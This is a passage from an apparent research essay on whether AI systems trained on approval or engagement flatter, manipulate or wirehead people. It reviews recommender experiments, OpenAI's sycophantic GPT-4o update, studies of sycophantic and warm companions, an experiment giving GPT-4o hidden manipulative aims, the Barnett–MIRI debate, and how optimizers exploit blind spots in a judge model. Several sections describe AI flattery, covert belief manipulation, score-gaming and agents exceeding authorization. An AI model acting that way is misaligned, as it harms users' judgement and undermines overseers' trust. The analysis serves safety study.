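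Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by what each user said they wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as before. An AI that took stated preferences at face value might therefore shield people from disagreement, which some might regret if they thought about it.

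The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the alternative ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per person. People may also have answered the survey with what they think they ought to want. Still, the results for political tweets are good evidence that a learner shouldn't treat engagement as a direct measure of preference.

### Do recommenders change people?

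The audit compared lists of tweets at one moment, so it can't show whether ranking changes what people want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell makes the stronger claim that it does. He says algorithms that maximize clicks will learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become more predictable, and that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism.

This is plausible, since it is easier to choose stories for a person who always clicks on one kind. But the source Russell cites is a magazine article he co-wrote, not an experiment. To confirm the claim, an experiment would have to show that a recommender changed people, that their clicks became easier to predict, and that the algorithm had learned to choose items because they had this effect.

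Good evidence shows that ranking can change some opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed in 2023 and paid them to stay there for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The experiment found no effect on which party people supported, hostility between the parties or wellbeing.

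Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

If the explanation is right, a preference-learning AI that began observing these users after the seven weeks would see them freely choosing to follow activists, and could take this as evidence that they had always wanted to. Turning off the original influence would not correct the mistake.

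But the experiment doesn't confirm Russell's claim. It didn't measure whether people became more predictable, and an opinion about Trump is only loosely related to what someone wants from life. The algorithm may have promoted conservative posts simply because they attracted engagement, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

Other studies have found little or no effect. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and detected no change in political attitudes (summarized in Gauthier and colleagues). This result would be expected if the algorithm's influence lasts after someone turns it off. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly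 9,000 people, in which slanted video recommendations had limited effects.

These results count against the idea that a few extreme recommendations quickly transform people. They are weaker evidence about slow change, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, had already acknowledged that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects. A shift of 0.005 standard deviations a day would be far too small for such experiments to detect, but would add up to about 1.8 standard deviations in a year if it continued at that rate.

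The kind of content may also matter. In another experiment on X, researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds, which affected how users felt about the opposing party. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert says that changing how much animosity a feed contains has a measurable effect, while changing its ideological mix often does little. The expert adds that the experiment took place at the height of the 2024 election campaign and measured only short-term effects.

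Ranking can shift some opinions and habits, but none of these experiments shows that a recommender learned to change people because changing them brought more clicks.

### The GPT-4o update

A 2025 update to ChatGPT gives clearer evidence of how users' approval can change an AI system. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

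The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

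Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but it did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model and later called that the wrong decision. The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in both.

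By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode resembles what Williams and colleagues found when they trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, but it happened in a product that 500 million people used each week. It is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account gives no figures for how much sycophancy increased. The account also doesn't measure what happened to the people who used the model.

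Supporters of continual correction can also point to this case, since OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days. The company planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change should help with flattery that users later regret, but not with a pleasure implant that keeps them satisfied.

### When people prefer the flattering answer

OpenAI's account does not show whether flattery harms the people who approve of it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first found that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Readers of an online forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models, on average, said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent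 of those posts.

In two experiments, people then received either flattering or more balanced responses from an AI. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined that it was theirs. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Compared with the balanced responses, the flattering ones had these effects:

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
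| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. They may have been reluctant to make amends partly because the AI mentioned the other person less often.

The experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologized. In the second experiment, nobody could check who had been at fault, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated. Either way, RLHF based on these ratings would favour the flattering answers, even for users who would rather have kept a friend than been flattered.

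*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study by Anthropic, examined about 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Because the study had only the conversations, it could identify a risk to users' judgement but could not measure how their judgement changed afterwards. Even at this low rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 severe cases daily.

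### Liking an AI companion less and missing it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the appeal of a friendly AI lasts. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults had short conversations with an AI every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once.

The researchers produced five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, by adjusting its internal activity. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship with the user, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in becoming closer to the user.

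The experiment measured liking and wanting separately, following the distinction drawn earlier in animals and drug users. After each conversation, people rated how engaging and likeable the AI was from 0 to 100. Each week they also reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which the researchers used to measure attachment.

In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at parting was 6 points higher on average for the warmer versions and rose faster over the month. People also felt less understood by the AI over time, especially by the warmer versions, which they never rated as more helpful. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks, but the warmer versions made people more likely to say they would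 seek AI companionship in future.

This looks like a mild form of wanting something more while liking it less. But most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, so some of it may have been ordinary regret. The experiment also relied on self-reports, so it can't show that the brain processes for wanting and liking had separated.

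A learner could draw very different conclusions about these people depending on which evidence it used. First-day ratings would make a warm personality look better than it turned out to be. Rising attachment would suggest that people valued the AI more each week, but their later ratings of how engaging it was would suggest the opposite. An AI that tracked all of these measures could notice the conflict and ask people about it.

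Training on approval might not produce an extremely affectionate companion, because people preferred moderate warmth to either coldness or intense warmth. But they also became most attached to the moderately warm versions, so a system with the most popular level of warmth would still encourage attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already moderately warm.

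The results don't settle whether AI companions are good for people. Kirk and colleagues cite other research that reports better moods and less loneliness among users. Their own study compared versions of an AI that researchers had adjusted directly, rather than one that had learned its personality from participants' approval. The study was also carefully monitored, and a company with an interest in keeping lonely users online might protect them less.

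### What changes with a more capable learner

A far more capable AI could avoid some of these mistakes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a platform that measured only the length of Maria's sessions couldn't distinguish helpful videos from compulsive ones. A better learner could also consider whether she had tried to limit her use, and ask her the next morning whether she was glad she had watched. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little extra data of this kind could help a platform understand its content. The failures of recommenders are therefore evidence against treating clicks as preferences, but much weaker evidence against an assistance game with a good human model.

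Greater capability could also make influence harder to detect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people to discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o, and measured their beliefs before and after. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI. Existing methods for detecting manipulative language were not useful for predicting how much people's beliefs had changed, so a filter that looks for such language could miss the conversations that change beliefs the most.

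Language models predicted the changes in belief moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Developers might use such predictions to warn people, but an AI rewarded for changing someone's mind could use them to choose what to tell that person. However, Shen and colleagues instructed the model to pursue its hidden aims, so their experiment doesn't show that models learn to do this from approval.

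Twitter's algorithm scored tweets by their likely engagement, and developers have mostly trained chatbots to win approval in short interactions. None of the systems in these studies was planning over anyone's lifetime. Such systems can change people without aiming to, but an AI that planned years ahead might have the incentives, described in earlier sections, to change people's preferences. The limited effects of 23 minutes of video recommendations are weak evidence about how strong those incentives would be.

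It is also hard to separate the effects of a learning method from those of the company using it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that a well-meaning platform can still fail its users if it misreads them, but it doesn't show how much of the harm from real platforms comes from misreading rather than from the pursuit of advertising revenue. The stated-preference ranking in the Twitter audit comes closest to separating the two, because it changed the objective while keeping the same tweets and users, but Milli and colleagues only simulated that ranking. In a better experiment, researchers would give the same learner different objectives, let it adapt to real users for several months, and then ask those users what they wanted.

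## Does a language model's knowledge of human values rule out naive wireheading?

A modern language model could probably predict much of what those users would say they wanted. Its training data include a vast amount of writing about people's lives, with many reasons for refusing artificial bliss. Optimists argue that this knowledge removes the original danger. The happiness maximizer used electrodes because its goal left out everything else people want. A language model asked to cheer up a lonely man suggests that he call a friend, and it can explain why he would object to having his brain wired instead.

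Whether this knowledge protects him depends on what the AI can do with it. It helps to separate four abilities:

- stating what people value, for example that they want friends as well as pleasure;
- predicting how people would judge a case that nobody has described before;
- using those judgements as an objective, so that the AI chooses actions because people would want them;
- keeping to that objective while searching hard for ways to score well.

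An AI could have the abilities near the top of the list without those further down, and the evidence gets thinner towards the end.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett carefully stated the optimists' case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (LessWrong, 2023). He addressed it to Yudkowsky and two colleagues at MIRI, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

In MIRI's older stories, a machine does harm because someone left something out of its goal. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone asks a genie to get his mother out of a building, and the genie throws her out. Soares used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods because Mickey Mouse's instructions omit everything else he cares about. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what people meant by such requests.

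Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligent machine to understand people. His claim was about "value identification", meaning the production of an explicit function that scores how good any outcome is. Understanding doesn't guarantee such a function, because an AI that understood people perfectly might lie about what they valued or say nothing. GPT-4, however, answered when people asked. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and use the answer as a human value function about as reliable as an average person's judgement. Engineers could then judge a pleasure implant by describing Maria's life with it and asking whether she would want it, without having to define happiness.

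Barnett argued that MIRI had expected two hard problems, specifying a function that captures human values and making an AI pursue it, and that the first had turned out easier than MIRI thought. As evidence that MIRI had expected the first to be hard, he quoted Soares's 2016 remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

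Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. The timing also matters because developers can at least try to use AI's understanding of people to make it safe, which they could not have done if machines had gained that understanding only on becoming superintelligent.

### Understanding people and caring about them

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would give a thumbs up. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from the harder task of getting it into the AI's preferences. He compared progress in language models to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need good bearings but can't be built for other reasons. On his account, the complexity of human values matters because it makes it even harder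 to get them into an AI's preferences.

An earlier MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, draws a parallel with people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Similarly, a happiness maximizer could read all the objections people have made to forced bliss and use them only to predict who would resist. Bostrom described an AI of this kind in 2014, so at least some of the older warnings did not depend on the AI misunderstanding people.

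One defender of MIRI's position said caring might be harder to produce than understanding because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs: its predictions fail. An AI that wants the wrong thing for Maria can still predict her perfectly, so nothing in its experience of the world corrects what it wants. Another reader objected that developers can penalize whatever they choose during training, including bad preferences. That is true as far as the training examples go. Developers can penalize every proposal for an electrode that they notice, but they can't separate a goal of giving Maria what she wants from a goal of winning her approval unless the two goals lead to different behavior in some examples.

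Another argument in the thread is that better knowledge of people makes the right goal more likely only if it makes that goal simpler relative to its rivals. Suppose training halves the probability of a goal for each extra bit (binary digit) it takes to describe. For an AI that knows little about people, "what Maria wants" takes 1,010 bits and "what Maria approves of" takes 1,000. If both goals fit the training data, approval is about 1,000 (2^10) times more likely. With an excellent model of Maria, the AI might need only 20 bits and 10, but approval is still about 1,000 times more likely because the gap is still 10 bits. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows which of the two goals real training favours, but the example shows why Barnett's evidence doesn't settle the question.

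Another commenter summarized Barnett's proposal as a short piece of code telling the AI to call GPT and ask what is good. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Barnett's defenders found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision, can't take in all the details and thinks more slowly than the AI. They argued that a language model built into the AI would have none of these disadvantages.

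The defenders are right that a built-in model would be a much better adviser. But both versions leave open why the AI would follow the advice. If engineers make the adviser's approval the AI's objective, the AI has a reason to follow the advice, but also to look for plans that the adviser approves by mistake.

Some readers doubted that the distinction between predicting human preferences and caring about them applies to language models. One asked what anyone had seen inside GPT-4 to show that it only predicted these preferences and did not share them. A commenter, Max H, replied with the example of a user who asks for a dangerous recipe. The answer depends mostly on whether the first word is "Sorry" or "Here", so whatever motivates the choice must fit into a single pass through the network. He doubted that this left room for anything like human motivation. Many newer models write out long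 reasoning before they answer, which weakens his argument.

Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, gave a more useful answer in the same discussion. He said current models do care about people's preferences, but the difficulty was always making powerful AIs care about them robustly. He meant that the AI should not also care about other things, should generalize correctly instead of, say, maximizing approval, and should not break down under much stronger optimization. This turns a dispute about inner motives into questions researchers can partly test.

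### Testing what models value

Language models can state human values well. Anthropic lists several of its Claude models among the contributors to the document that describes how Claude should behave. But a model's answer to one question could just repeat something from its training data, so researchers have looked for consistency across many choices.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's stated preferences fit together into a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number. They used a Thurstonian model, in which the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcomes A and B have averages μ_A and μ_B and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the standard formula is

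P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose a language model chooses an ordinary life over permanent bliss 84 per cent of the time. The ordinary life's average is then higher by about √(σ_A² + σ_B²). If the model also usually chose bliss over a life of travel, and a life of travel over an ordinary life, its choices would run in a circle and no set of averages could fit them.

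The fit improved as models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that more capable models have more coherent values, and that adjusting their outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them as they become more autonomous. They propose "utility control", which aims to change the values themselves. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on their method, adds that other researchers have changed specific behaviours by altering a model's internal representations. This suggests that models' preferences have some basis inside the network and are not just repeated phrases.

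These results count against the view that language models merely parrot opinions, but they have little bearing on wireheading. Coherent values aren't necessarily good, since a model that always chose the outcome with the most pleasure would be perfectly coherent. The method also measures the model's own choices, which may differ from its prediction of what Maria would choose. Those choices are between two descriptions, so the method doesn't test how the model acts.

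The experience machine would make a more direct test. Researchers could give a model Nozick's question, the reversed version in which the person is already inside, and the version with Boris, and compare its answers with those of the people surveyed. But a model that refused the machine might only be repeating what philosophers have written about it. Researchers would learn more by putting a model in charge of a simulated care home, where a harmless sedative raises the residents' reported satisfaction, and seeing whether it gives them the drug.

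It is harder to assess whether a model can predict people's judgements in unfamiliar cases than whether it can state their values. Barnett set the standard at an average person's reliability and offered to bet that AI would soon reach it. This standard seems reasonable for most everyday dilemmas, but people disagree about permanent bliss and change their answers depending on how the question is worded, so a model could match the average answer exactly and still be wrong about Maria. Evidence that models can predict individuals is modest so far. In the experiment with hidden aims described in the previous section, language models predicted changes in people's beliefs only moderately well.

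Developers could instead ask a model what a wiser and better-informed Maria would want. One of Barnett's readers objected that the model would then have to interpret "wiser" for a kind of person who has never existed. People use the word inconsistently, and their writing contains no examples of humans so greatly improved. The model would produce a fluent answer anyway, and Maria would have no way to check it.

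### What companies tell their models to do

Companies already use RLHF to try to make models act on their knowledge of human values. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model they have already trained. Stephen McAleese, another of Barnett's commenters, argued that the reward model should therefore contain all of the language model's knowledge, which makes an AI's predictions harder to distinguish from its preferences.

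But a reward model can contain knowledge without using it. In a study of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic examined a preference model, which serves as a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*, the preference model sometimes scored answers that could weaken users' judgement or independence above available answers without that risk. The researchers warned that standard training may not reliably reduce the problem if the training data mainly record short-term satisfaction. The underlying language model could presumably have explained why dependence is bad for people, but the preference model's scores did not consistently reflect that knowledge.

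Companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's page about societal impacts says that Claude should avoid "fostering excessive engagement", and that telling people what they want to hear may "jeopardize their long-term wellbeing".

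Both companies have also tried to define unhealthy dependence. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* treats attachment and reliance as factors that make other harms worse. It distinguishes someone who asks whether to send a message now from someone who hands over every decision.

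These rules address mild versions of the problems in this report much more directly than "make people happy" would. By OpenAI's definition, a chatbot that gradually replaced Maria's friends would be failing even if she enjoyed every conversation. "Long-term wellbeing" is less clear, because if hedonism about well-being is true, a safe bliss device would greatly improve Maria's long-term wellbeing. The phrase rules out the device only if the model interprets it more broadly. A language model trained on human writing probably would, which supports Barnett's view.

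OpenAI's approach includes a second protection, which doesn't depend on how well the model understands people. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The model should instead follow instructions in an order of priority that puts OpenAI's fixed safety rules above the wishes of developers and users. It should also favour reversible actions, keep them proportionate to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises. A permanent implant that nobody had asked for would violate nearly all of these requirements. So today's assistants differ from the happiness maximizer partly because their developers have told them not to maximize anyone's happiness on their own initiative. If a company later asked a more autonomous system to do so, this protection would be lost, even if the system understood people better than any current model does.

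Written rules describe intended behaviour, and models don't always follow them. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance from Claude. Willison (2026) quotes its results:

| Subject | Conversations with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |

The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude could no doubt have described this standard accurately even in the conversations where it fell short. Overall, though, it met the standard most of the time.

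OpenAI reports progress too. Search Engine Journal says that after an October update, GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour, according to OpenAI's own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. OpenAI has also published a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, and says that newer models do better on them. It notes that the comparison slightly disadvantages older models, because it tested them against rules written after their release.

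OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the rules, accidentally teach something that conflicts with them, or miss rare situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, attributes model behaviour to both deliberate design and how that design generalizes, with intended and unintended results. OpenAI acknowledges these difficulties in ordinary chatbots, and they match what MIRI's side said was difficult.

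### When the AI searches for high scores

Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement from a value function. Ordinary people recognize that flooding a room to fill a cauldron is wrong, and MIRI's stories never seemed to require anything deeper. Naive wireheading is especially easy to judge, because someone can reject a plan to operate on Maria's brain against her will without understanding everything she values.

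The difficulty is that a capable AI might examine a huge number of plans. Suppose a language model judges each one, and wrongly approves one wireheading plan in a thousand. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one such plan gets through is 1 − 0.999^n after n attempts:

| Wireheading plans the AI considers | Chance that the judge approves at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
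| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

If the AI's objective is to maximize the judge's score, and the judge gives some bad options very high scores by mistake, the AI will choose one of those options. The same judge would be an excellent safeguard for a chatbot that makes a single suggestion, but a poor one for an AI that tries thousands of variations.

Real mistakes would not be independent, which could help or hurt. A judge that understood well why people object to forced surgery might reject all 5,000 plans. But if it had a blind spot, such as for plans that describe the electrode as a treatment for low mood, it could approve many of them. Jailbreaks are evidence that models have such blind spots. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, usually even though the model has the knowledge to refuse correctly. Kovarik said that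 he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resisted jailbreaks without extra filters on their inputs or outputs.

In 2026 capable AI agents still sometimes went beyond what their users had authorized. This shows that an AI pursuing a task can understand a limit and still not respect it, but it is not evidence of an urge to wirehead anyone.

Developers could avoid some of this by not asking the AI to find the highest-scoring plan. One reader suggested in reply to Barnett that an AI's values should include "low impact" and "soft optimization" (settling for a good plan without searching for an extreme one). The reader added that models can't learn these values from human life, because people don't have them. Another reader answered that people have written about both ideas, so a language model already knows what they mean. This extends Barnett's argument from happiness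 to caution, and the same reply applies, because developers would still have to make the AI act on the idea.

### Which failures knowledge prevents

Barnett is right about the literal misreading. An assistant built on a language model interprets ordinary instructions using what it has learned about people, so it is unlikely to take "make people happy" as a request for electrodes. Naive wireheading could return if developers gave a powerful AI a separate numerical target, such as the satisfaction reports that Silver and Sutton propose, because the AI's understanding of English would not change what the number measured.

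Understanding the instruction does much less to prevent a wrong extrapolation. A model asked whether Maria would, on reflection, choose safe, permanent bliss has to judge an option nobody has faced, and it can understand the question and still answer wrongly.

An AI also does not need to misunderstand people to influence what they want. It could understand that Maria values her friends today, and that she would value them less after a year of evenings spent talking to it. Its objective would determine whether it tried to prevent that change, ignored it or brought it about.

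Better knowledge of human values may even make it easier for a model to optimize for approval. A model that can list the reasons people give for refusing an implant can also work out which of those reasons would occur to Maria, and how to describe the implant so that she doesn't think of any of them.
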